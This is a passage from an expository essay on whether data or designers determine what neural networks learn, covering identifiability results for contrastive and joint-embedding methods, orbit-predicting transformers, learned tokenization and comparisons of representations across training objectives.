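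The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The seed mattered enough that a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one. The team could not pick out the good runs without labels, because quantities that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Settings that had done well on one collection did at least as well as a random pick 80.7% of the time when tried again on the same collection and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different collection chosen at random, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

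These networks were small, and the study is now out of date as a survey of methods. It still gives reason to doubt that designers decide whatever the data leave open. The designers of these methods wanted a particular kind of representation, but whether they got it often depended on the random seed.

### What pairs of views add

The impossibility results apply to observations with nothing to connect one to another. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* describes one way around them. It assumes that each observation comes with a second visible quantity, such as a time stamp or a class label, and that the hidden factors are independent of each other once that quantity is known. If the quantity affects the factors in a rich enough way, the data can reveal them even through nonlinear mixing. But someone has to record that quantity and be right that it affects the factors in this way.

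Contrastive learning gets its extra information from knowing which two views belong together. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that the factors that generate the data are spread evenly over a sphere, that no two settings of the factors produce the same picture, and that a view with factors z has a partner with factors z̃ with a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so nearby settings are more likely to be partners. They show that, under these assumptions and with unlimited negatives, an encoder that minimises the contrastive loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

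The proof first shows that the loss becomes a measure of the mismatch between the true distribution of partners and the distribution implied by the encoder's similarities. This mismatch is smallest when the similarity between any two codes matches the similarity between their factors. A map of the sphere that preserves all similarities can only rotate or reflect it. The pairs therefore rule out every nonlinear scrambling of the factors but not a rotation or reflection, which is the same ambiguity as in the disc example.

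The rotation ambiguity can also be removed if the pairs differ in a suitable way. Suppose the chance of a partner depends on the sum of the changes in position and size, |Δz₁| + |Δz₂|. Equally likely partners then lie on a diamond around the original, with corners that point along the true axes, so a rotated code no longer fits. With the usual straight-line distance, they lie on a circle, which rotation leaves unchanged. The engineer's loss has to use the same measure of distance as the process that generated the pairs, and Zimmermann and colleagues say that choosing it takes some knowledge of how the data arose.

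In the simulations, a network with random weights scrambled ten factors. A linear readout of the learned code explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors when the assumptions held, and over 98% in every mismatched case tabulated. The score for recovering individual factors was between 98% and 100% when the assumptions matched, but between 44% and 60% when the code was unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of partners was round. Recovery also failed when the factors clustered more tightly than the partners did, because partners are then no more alike than unrelated samples.

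In real pairs, some factors change much more than others. A follow-up paper named after the loss, *InfoNCE* (2024), allows for this and proves recovery up to rotations within separate blocks of factors. This uneven variation helps by keeping some factors from mixing with others.

When engineers make the pairs by distorting photographs, some factors never change. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) calls these factors "content" and those that may change "style". Its theorem, unlike those of classical ICA, allows factors to depend on one another, as when an animal's species influences its colour. If the process that generates the pictures is smooth and invertible, training on matched views, with a safeguard against collapse, separates the content from the style. However, it recovers the content only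 as a block and may mix the individual factors within it.

Content means whatever the distortions leave unchanged. A bird's colour is content if the generator only crops the photograph, but style if it also shifts the hues. The theorem guarantees that the encoder will follow the engineer's division, but it gives no reason to prefer that division to another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the design of distortions as arguably "a form of weak supervision". Style is harder to identify than content. *SplitJEPA* (2026) proves that nonlinear mixtures of the shared and changing factors can account for exactly the same observations as the original factors, unless the theory adds further structure.

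### Gaussian worlds and other shapes

LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint narrows down the linear changes that the plain joint-embedding loss leaves open. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that the world's factors are themselves independent standard normals and that the factors of the second view are

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how alike the views are. They prove that the best possible LeJEPA encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

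The argument rests on how quickly different features fade between views. If ρ is 0.9, a feature that is linear in the factors has a correlation of 0.9 across the two views. A purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. If a feature has shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variance in these parts, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

and it reaches ρ only when all of the variance is in the linear part. Matching the views as closely as possible therefore removes every curve and fold, and the round Gaussian shape leaves nothing but rotations and reflections.

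Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same from one view to the next, linear recovery is certain only for the Gaussian one. They concede that nobody can learn from observations alone whether the world's factors are Gaussian. They argue that many are, because sums of many small influences tend towards a bell curve, which is a reasonable argument but not evidence.

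In simulations with as many as 2,048 factors, a linear readout of the learned code explained over 99.9% of the variance. With 4,096 factors the figure fell to 66%, but a larger batch brought it back above 99.9%. The architecture of those encoders matched the process that scrambled the factors, which can't be assumed for real encoders. Results were worse with pictures of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the joint angles varied as the theorem requires, the readout explained up to 95% of their variance. When the pictures came from an arm pursuing goals, it explained at most 80% for the first joint and 87% for the second, and almost nothing for the second when the two views were only a frame or two apart. In the other direction, the angles linearly explained no more than about half of the variation in the code, so the code was far from a rotated copy of them. The arm and the drawing software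 were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the arm had moved. Klindt and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever collects the data use something closer to an even random walk.

A robot's joint angles also wrap around, as compass bearings do, so they don't form a Gaussian cloud. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to curved spaces and finds that the distribution the designer prescribes for the codes has to match the geometry of the factors, so the designer has to know something about that geometry before the encoder can recover the factors. A Gaussian can suit the position of a robot on a flat floor, but the direction from which a camera views an object needs a distribution on a sphere, and the angles of two rotating joints need one on a torus, the surface of a ring.

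Recovering individual factors requires more structure. *DSReg* (2026), which aims to recover each factor up to order and sign, notes that a joint-embedding method by itself reaches only linear identifiability, which is weaker. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a joint-embedding system that observes actions can recover the separate factors, each up to its own change of scale or shape, if different actions alter the world's dynamics in sufficiently varied ways. The actions serve as the auxiliary variable, and a designer normally decides which actions the system can take.

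### Language models that agree

Language models have no paired views, but they do have a shared task. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked when two networks with the same predictions must have the same code. They consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), hold a vector w_y for each possible target y, and predict

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·w_y) / Σ exp(f(x)·w_y′)

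where the sum runs over all candidates y′. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT belong to this family. Suppose that a second network, with f′ and w′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of token a by that of token b cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

f(x)·(w_a − w_b) = f′(x)·(w′_a − w′_b)

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If each code has M numbers, then M sufficiently different pairs determine one code from the other, and f′(x) = A f(x) with the same matrix A for every input. This requires at least M + 1 possible targets. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is large enough, but the small encoder's codes have 64 numbers and would need at least 65 labels, so the two labels "cat" and "truck" are too few.

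If different networks make identical predictions, the engineers' choice of task and vocabulary determines their final code up to a linear map. Real networks only approach this limit. Even when two networks agree perfectly, their code may not correspond to anything in the world.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to supply the link to the world. They suppose that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as a text's topic and mood, generate both the text so far and the next token. The text has to determine the concepts almost completely, the tokens have to be varied enough, and switching from one token to another must not change the probabilities of the concepts too sharply. Then

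f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

so that the code is roughly a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a related result, also on the condition that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. That is a lot to ask of a text that has got as far as "The bank".

Better text would also not determine which concepts to use in describing it. The index i in the formula runs over combinations of concepts. With two topics and two moods, the combinations are cheerful sport, gloomy sport, cheerful politics and gloomy politics. They can be described by topic and mood, or by topic and whether the text is "either cheerful sport or gloomy politics". Both descriptions give every text the same probability. The theorem may explain why a network's code carries information about the combinations, but people chose to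 call topic and mood the concepts.

### The ugly duckling

The physicist Satosi Watanabe had made a much more general point of this kind in 1969. Suppose two swans and a duckling stand in a row, with the duckling at the right-hand end, and every possible grouping of them counts as a property. There are eight groupings, including the empty one. One contains just the two swans ("white"), and another contains the left-hand swan and the duckling ("at an end of the row"). The two swans agree on four of the eight, because they are both in two of the groupings and both out of two others. Each swan also agrees with the duckling on four. With n objects there are 2ⁿ groupings, and any two distinct objects agree on exactly half of them. A duckling is therefore as similar to a swan as one swan is to another, which is why Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem.

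Some pairs of objects are more alike than others only if some properties count for more. If "white" counts three times and everything else once, the two swans score 6, while a swan and the duckling score 4. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe grouped his theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", a made-up colour word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either word.

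The philosopher Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion absurd and examines which assumptions to give up to avoid it. One option is a sparse conception of properties, on which only some groupings correspond to genuine properties. If that is right, the world determines some of the weighting, but a learner would still have to find out which properties are genuine. A pattern-recognition blog post, 37steps' *aristotle ugly duckling theorem*, says more bluntly, before introducing the theorem, that the job needs "somebody with a good idea about the features to choose".

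### From "some bias" to "the designers' ontology"

The theorem shows that a learner needs unequal weights, but not that a person has to set them property by property. A person can instead write a general rule, such as "give more weight to properties that help to predict the rest of the photograph", and let the data determine the weights. In a large collection of bird photographs, white feathers would often appear with long necks and water, while standing at the end of a row would predict little else. The rule would therefore give more weight to whiteness, even though it doesn't mention it.

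Bayes's rule shows more exactly where a bias matters. For two hypotheses A and B and data D,

P(A | D)/P(B | D) = [P(D | A)/P(D | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)]

The last ratio is the bias, the learner's initial preference. Suppose it favours B by a million to one, but A makes each photograph 1% more probable. After about 1,400 photographs the two are level, and from then on A is ahead. Now let A be "position and size" and B be "the two mixtures". Both make every photograph equally probable, so the first ratio on the right is always 1, and the initial preference survives any amount of data. With enough data, the bias therefore decides only between hypotheses that the data cannot tell apart. Which hypotheses those are depends on what else the learner has. Single, unrelated photographs leave many kinds of nonlinear scrambling undetermined. Under Klindt and colleagues' assumptions, only a rotation or reflection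 remains undetermined.

Their assumptions also don't include a list of features. The same loss would find joint angles in pictures of an arm, and position and size in pictures of a disc, up to a rotation. It can also reveal part of the format. In tests with eight true factors, the team varied the encoder's output size and could tell from the spread of the codes, without labels, when the output had more numbers than there were factors. However, the rotation leaves much undetermined in a large code, since a rotation of 64 numbers involves 2,016 independent angles.

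Whether those angles matter depends on how the code is used. A linear readout can undo any rotation. Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner finds the same best plan in a rotated code as in the true factors, provided that rotation doesn't change its cost function. For such a planner, there is no fact about whether its categories are position and size or mixtures of the two. The angles do matter to anyone trying to infer the system's ontology, the kinds of things it distinguishes, from the individual numbers in its code.

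So the need for some bias does not, in general, mean that designers fix a system's ontology, though in a particular system they may. For instance, if engineers shift the colours of every photograph, the system will not learn to treat colour as relevant, however many photographs they use.

Even a general bias, such as a preference for simple descriptions, depends on human choices, because a description's length depends on the vocabulary used to write it. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "green" needs a long definition that mentions a date. A neural network's closest equivalent to this vocabulary is its architecture and the form of its input.

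## How input coding and architecture decide what is learned

When several descriptions fit the data equally well, the input coding and the network's architecture can determine which one the network learns. Planetary orbits are a good test case because physicists have two descriptions of them. Kepler described an orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, while Newton explained it as the result of the sun pulling on the planet at every moment. For a single light planet, both give the same path. Two teams have trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits and then looked for these descriptions in the trained networks.

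### Orbits as a language

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate axis from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins, so that every coordinate became a token. Each sequence listed the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and they trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict what came next.

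The predictions were excellent. One step ahead, the squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. The team then tested whether the network had got from there to Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

in which F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the network further to output the force on a planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

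They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of systems, the resulting formula had force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The other four samples each gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. With a simple model that received the true masses and positions, the regression found Newton's law for all five samples.

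That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because a light planet's mass has practically no effect on its orbit and so cannot be inferred from positions alone. The team compensated by supplying two true forces from every test orbit. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, and the regression still returned a wrong formula, with the force proportional to m₁/exp(r). The missing masses therefore don't explain the whole failure.

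### Respecting and distinguishing states

A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn other quantities besides force. Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It starts from a proposed world model, meaning a set of states and a rule φ that assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board. The same moves in a different order can lead to the same board.

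The probe flips a coin for every board to label it 0 or 1. It trains a copy of the network on 100 move lists with these labels and records the copy's output for other move lists. Then it starts again with new coin flips, 100 times in all. Since the labels are meaningless, there is no correct answer for a board that was not among the examples. But the outputs reveal which inputs the network treats as alike:

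respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here m(x) is the copy's output for input x. If the network generalises by board, two move lists that end in the same board should get the same output, and lists that end in different boards should often get different ones. Each property has its own score, and both are needed because a network that always outputs 1 would score perfectly on the first without distinguishing any boards. The team rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

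For the orbits, where states vary continuously, the labels were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often treated orbits in very different states as alike, and orbits in nearly the same state as different.

They also tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a much simpler world, a line of five positions with the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The scores after training on next-move prediction were:

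| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Within each world, all five had the same data and objective, and more than 99% of their top predictions were legal moves, but they generalised quite differently. (Legality is a weak test on the line, since a network that always predicted "stay" would never make an illegal move.) The LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, did best on the line, plausibly because this memory suits a position that changes one step at a time. It did worst on both scores in Othello.

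The Othello networks tended to err by treating different boards as the same when those boards allowed the same next moves. Their training had directly tested only the next move.

A network can score low and still have learned something about the board. Pretraining on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy at a later task, telling which colour had more discs, from 75% to 96%, but its distinguishing score was lower than that of an untrained transformer (0.62 against 0.84). With only 100 examples per run, the probe measures how a network generalises from little data rather than everything it can use.

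### Seven thousand bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason that the orbit transformer had failed, and began with the bins. A horizontal coordinate of x AU goes into bin number

k = ⌊(x/50 + 1) × 3,500⌋

so a planet at x = 1 is in bin 3,570. If it moves outwards by a seventieth of an AU, about two million kilometres, it enters bin 3,571. Any person can tell that these bins are neighbours. But the transformer starts with a separate list of 768 random numbers for each bin, and nothing in those lists makes bin 3,570 more similar to bin 3,571 than to bin 12. The order of all 7,000 has to come from the training data.

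The network learned only part of the map. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa's team had released and fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's true coordinate from the 768 numbers that represent it. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect and random numbers would give about 0. The map had left and right roughly in order, but it scrambled nearby bins, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. These local errors matter because the Earth's whole orbit is only 140 bins wide. Without a good map, a network can hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on their square. Liu and colleagues grant that a good map could exist in a form that a linear probe misses, but they also show that other settings produce a good linear one.

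To find those settings, they trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. The flaws in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

with V for the number of bins and D for the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Longer lists of numbers per bin hardly helped beyond a length of about eight. At large scale, cutting the bins from 7,000 to 128 made a dramatic difference, though such wide bins also blur the predictions.

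The obvious alternative is to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers, which makes the map unnecessary. Vafa's team had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found out why. When the network predicts a whole path, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins hold this in check by pulling every prediction back to one of a fixed set of values. The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training:

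L = Σ ‖r_{i+1} − f(r_i + σε_i, …, r_0 + σε_0)‖²

where r_i is the position at step i, ε_i is fresh Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. The network then has to predict the true next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, much as it must when it continues its own path. At the best noise level, plain numbers beat bins for every amount of data tested. Without noise, they lost to the best binned version when data were plentiful, as they were in the original experiment.

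### A context of two or a hundred

The repaired network predicted well but still did not encode force precisely. Liu and colleagues then changed its context length, the number of past positions it can use at once. With a context of 100, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9. They recovered the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector that gives its direction and how stretched it is, with an R² of about 0.998. With a context of 2, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and roughly 0.9 for the ellipse. Lengths in between gave a steady transition.

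A little mechanics explains why two positions favour force. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, with Δt = 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199). If nothing pulled on it, it would go on in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). It actually arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The difference of −0.040 is the sun's pull, −1 × 0.2². A network that has only two positions must supply a correction very much like this one, while a network with a hundred can fit the whole curve and continue it.

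The sun has the same mass in all these simulations, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and two successive positions are normally enough to determine the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore had enough information to work out both the force and the ellipse, and the context length affected which one they learned to represent explicitly.

So a single architectural number determined whether the model learned Kepler's concepts or Newton's. This is good evidence for Roitblat's view that people do much of the work, especially since Liu and colleagues chose 2 because they already knew that Newtonian mechanics needs just the current and the previous position. The choice of 2 also depends on the sun's mass being constant. In Vafa's data the sun's mass varied, and two positions alone are not enough to determine how strongly a particular sun pulls.

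Still, nobody supplied either concept. The number 2 does not imply an inverse-square law and would suit a weight on a spring just as well. The network learned the gravitational pull from the orbits during training. Earlier physics networks had far more knowledge built in. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation with an architecture that already included his laws of motion.

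Longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an error in one position matters less when there are a hundred. An automatic search that tried many context lengths and kept the one with the lowest error would therefore have chosen the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. People prefer the Newtonian network because they want a law that carries over to new situations. Liu and colleagues expect it to do better on paths unlike those in its training data, but they offer this as speculation and did not test it. The expectation seems reasonable for forces in general, because a planet near two stars no longer follows an ellipse, but the stars' pulls still add up. It may not hold for a network trained on the pull of one sun.

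### Where one token ends and the next begins

Most language models also depend on units fixed before training, usually tokens produced by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text (one for an English letter, three for a typical Chinese character), and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Nobody picks the tokens one by one, but the language model cannot change them during training.

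The Byte Latent Transformer drops the fixed vocabulary. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, first trained a small model to predict the next byte and then measured its uncertainty at each point as the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

summed over the possible next bytes v. A new "patch" begins wherever the entropy passes a threshold. After the question of who composed *The Magic Flute*, for example, the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once there is an "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. The large main network runs once per patch, so it does more work where the text is less predictable.

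At 8 billion parameters and equal training compute, this model averaged 61.1 on seven standard tests, compared with 60.0 for a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer. On a spelling task it scored 99.9% and the tokenized model scored 1.1%, because a token gives no direct access to its letters. The boundaries depend on the data, but people set the threshold to get the patch size they wanted, and they lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 for the standard tests because this improved the scores. The small model is also not trained on how useful its boundaries are, which is why *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes this approach as a heuristic.

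H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its boundaries together with everything else. An encoder turns each byte into a vector, and the network computes

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

where q_t and k_{t−1} are learned projections of the current vector and the previous one. If they point in the same direction, p_t is 0. If they are at right angles or further apart, p_t is at least 0.5, and a new chunk begins. A yes-or-no decision gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so H-Net blends uncertain chunks with the ones before them, which allows the prediction error to adjust the boundaries gradually.

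Like joint-embedding methods, this objective has trivial solutions. The network could make nearly every byte its own chunk, which saves no work, or merge so many bytes that it loses information. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a loss that pulls the average chunk towards a preset length. The loss constrains the network only loosely. With a target of 6 bytes, training settled at an average of 4.8, close to the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokenizer.

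An H-Net can also group its chunks into larger chunks. At the larger of two sizes, a two-stage H-Net averaged 58.2% on seven tests, compared with 55.5% for a tokenized transformer with the same data and compute. On a Chinese test, it scored 66.3% and the tokenized model scored 59.9%. On human DNA, which has no spaces or words, a one-stage H-Net needed about 3.6 times less data than a network without chunks.

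It is less clear how much of this gain comes from learning the boundaries. In English, the one-stage H-Net mostly put boundaries at spaces and averaged 56.2%, while the same design with a hand-written rule for spaces averaged 57.1%. On computer code, the two-stage version performed almost the same as the rule. The comparison has no two-stage model with hand-written boundaries, so some of the gain may come from the extra stage. People also chose the number of stages, the target lengths and the use of bytes. They chose the principle that a boundary belongs where neighbouring vectors differ, too, which Hwang and colleagues call an inductive bias.

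*SOMBRERO* (2026), a later study of boundary placement, suggests that learned chunking may allow the widest range of possible tokens. Which tokens are learned still depends on the method, as Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) found in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* They trained H-Net and a segmental language model, which takes into account every way of splitting a word, on news and web text in 18 languages. They compared the learned units with morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, H-Net's agreement with morphemes stayed below 0.1 in every language, while the segmental model's reached 0.26 in Telugu and 0.65 in Hindi.

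Both methods learned to predict text, but they learned different units. This is partly because the segmental model cannot join words together or use units longer than five characters, while H-Net can do both. Neither model was trained to find linguistically correct units. The segmental model split one Tamil word correctly early in training but later switched to a wrong split, presumably because the wrong split predicted the text better. These models were tiny, with two to three million parameters, and larger ones might agree more.

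In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on bytes, without any chunking machinery. When their one-billion-parameter model copied a string of English words with the spaces removed, its middle layers drew repeatedly on a few positions near the ends of words, as if each held a summary of the word. The researchers then averaged the positions over short spans in 7 of the 28 layers, which left those layers with about a quarter as many positions. Performance stayed close to normal without retraining, while the same change badly damaged a tokenized model. This suggests that something like a tokenizer had formed inside the network, although a separate small model, not the network's own favoured positions, determined the spans.

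The byte model beat the tokenized one at equal size but lost to it at equal compute, so the fixed tokenizer still has a practical advantage. To help the byte model, Wang and colleagues gave it extra codes for short runs of bytes and fed it bytes in groups of four for the first 30% of training.

### Filters that nobody wired in

Sutton counts convolution among the few things people still build into vision networks. It builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern useful in one place is useful everywhere. The small encoder has neither assumption built in. Each of its first 256 sums has a weight for all 3,072 input numbers, whereas a typical convolutional filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours and has 27 weights. The encoder could imitate such filters if most of its weights were zero. In 2022, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt asked whether a fully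 connected network would learn to do something like this through training.

Ingrosso and Goldt made artificial scenes whose statistics were the same at every position, and trained a two-layer network to tell apart two classes that differed in how far correlations between pixels extended. Many hidden units each learned to respond to one small patch, and together the patches covered the scene. The resulting filters matched those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. When Ingrosso and Goldt used Gaussian scenes with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, the localised filters did not appear. The filters became localised because of non-Gaussian structure such as sharp edges, which is common in natural photographs. Linear independent component analysis also depends on non-Gaussian data.

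The designers still supplied the labels, the number of layers, and scenes with the necessary regularity. Nothing forced the units to share a filter, so each had to learn its own. But the network did learn on its own which pixels were neighbours. A fully connected layer has no built-in information about the layout of a picture, so shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way doesn't affect how well it learns. The orbit transformer had a similar task with its 7,000 bins and only partly succeeded. A convolutional network gets the layout from its designer and therefore needs much less data, but shuffling the pixels removes that advantage.

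## Whether different training objectives lead to the same representation

So far, networks trained in quite different ways have tended to agree on broad groupings of things but much less on fine detail. One would expect the objective to have the clearest effect on what a network learns, because gradient descent only improves the score that the objective defines. If designers fix a network's ontology in this way, networks trained on different objectives should have different representations, and if the world fixes it, they should largely agree. The results fall in between, and it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from what people put into the training.

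### Comparing two codes

To compare two networks' codes, researchers compare relations among inputs. They run the same photographs through both networks and check whether photographs that are close together in one code are also close in the other. Comparing the codes number by number makes no sense, because one network may put out 64 numbers and another 768. Even in two copies of the small encoder, trained from different random starts, the ninth number need not represent the same thing.

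Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this for all pairs of photographs at once. For 1,000 photographs, each network yields a table of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, each of which is the similarity between two photographs' codes. After subtracting the row and column averages from both tables, K and L, the program compares them entry by entry:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating a code doesn't change its table, so CKA ignores rotations. Unlabelled data often leave the rotation undetermined anyway. Stretching a code along one direction does change the table, even though a linear readout could undo the stretch.

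Two networks can have a low CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are, even when they share an objective. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear autoencoders, which compress and rebuild an input using only weighted sums. Each pair differed only in their random starting parameters and training samples. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples upwards. So a low CKA between networks with different objectives doesn't prove that the objectives caused it.

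Another measure counts mutual nearest neighbours and ignores distances. Suppose the two photographs nearest to photograph a are b and c in one code, but b and d in the other. These pairs share one member out of two, so the overlap for a is 1/2. The score is the average overlap over all photographs. Whether 1/2 is a high score depends on the size of the collection. With k neighbours and n photographs, unrelated codes overlap by k/(n − 1) on average. With two neighbours among five photographs, that is 2/4, so a score of 1/2 would mean the two networks agree no better than chance. With ten neighbours among 1,024 photographs, a common set-up, the overlap expected by chance is about 1%.

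### With labels and without

Early studies compared supervised networks, which are trained on human labels, with self-supervised ones. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that most self-supervised image networks made errors on much the same pictures as supervised networks. Both kinds were biased towards texture, so they tended to classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used "stitching", which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Supervised and self-supervised networks worked well when stitched together. This shows that their representations are compatible, but not that they are the same, because the joining layer can undo many differences.

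Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared supervised and self-supervised networks layer by layer. They trained the same architecture, a ResNet-50, on the same small photographs of ten kinds of object, three times with labels and three times with SimCLR's contrastive loss. A ResNet keeps a running representation of the image and adds a correction to it at each stage. Beyond the earliest layers, the corrections differed considerably between the two methods, but the running representations stayed similar until the last few layers, where they quickly diverged. In those last layers, the supervised network's representations clustered by class, while SimCLR's became insensitive to distortions such as cropping and colour changes.

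Learning to ignore SimCLR's distortions also made the classes easier to separate, even though the network never received a label, but learning the classes did not make the supervised network ignore the distortions. Grigg and colleagues attribute SimCLR's success at classification more to what its middle layers contain than to its final layers.

This is modest evidence against the idea that the objective determines everything. Both methods used the same photographs and architecture. SimCLR's designers had also picked distortions that improve object recognition, so the two objectives were more similar than they look.

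Shared training data may matter more than the architecture or the objective. In 2024, Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision networks by how well their representations predict activity in the human visual cortex. When they held other factors constant, changing the architecture or the objective made little difference, while changing the training images had the largest and most consistent effect. However, they measured how well each network matched the brain, and networks with clearly different representations could match it equally well.

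### Raccoons, sunflowers and satellites

A similarity score also depends on the test pictures, since two networks might represent raccoons similarly and sunflowers differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that a representation depends on both the network and its input, so the properties of the networks alone are unlikely to explain why their representations are similar.

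In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the similarity between models' representations depends on the dataset, using 64 vision models and 23 datasets. The models fell into three groups by training objective: classification with labels, self-supervised learning, and matching images with text. For each dataset, the researchers used CKA to score the similarity of every pair of models, which gave 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores from different datasets. A high correlation means that if models A and B are more alike than A and C on photographs of fruit, they are probably also more alike on satellite images.

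The training objective was a crucial factor in how well the similarities between models carried over, while architecture and size were not major factors. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those among supervised models varied more. A plausible reason is that labels only require a network to separate the classes in its training set, so supervised networks can differ more in how they represent other pictures. The image-text models were the most similar to one another, and when the team mapped all the models by similarity, the models grouped most clearly by training objective.

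That is evidence of the designers' influence, but consistency is different from similarity. A group of models could differ a great deal and still be perfectly consistent if their differences followed the same pattern on every dataset. Ciernik and colleagues also caution that the attributes they compared tend to occur together. Image-text models, for instance, need captioned pictures, so models that share an objective are usually trained on similar kinds of data.

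### The Platonic hypothesis

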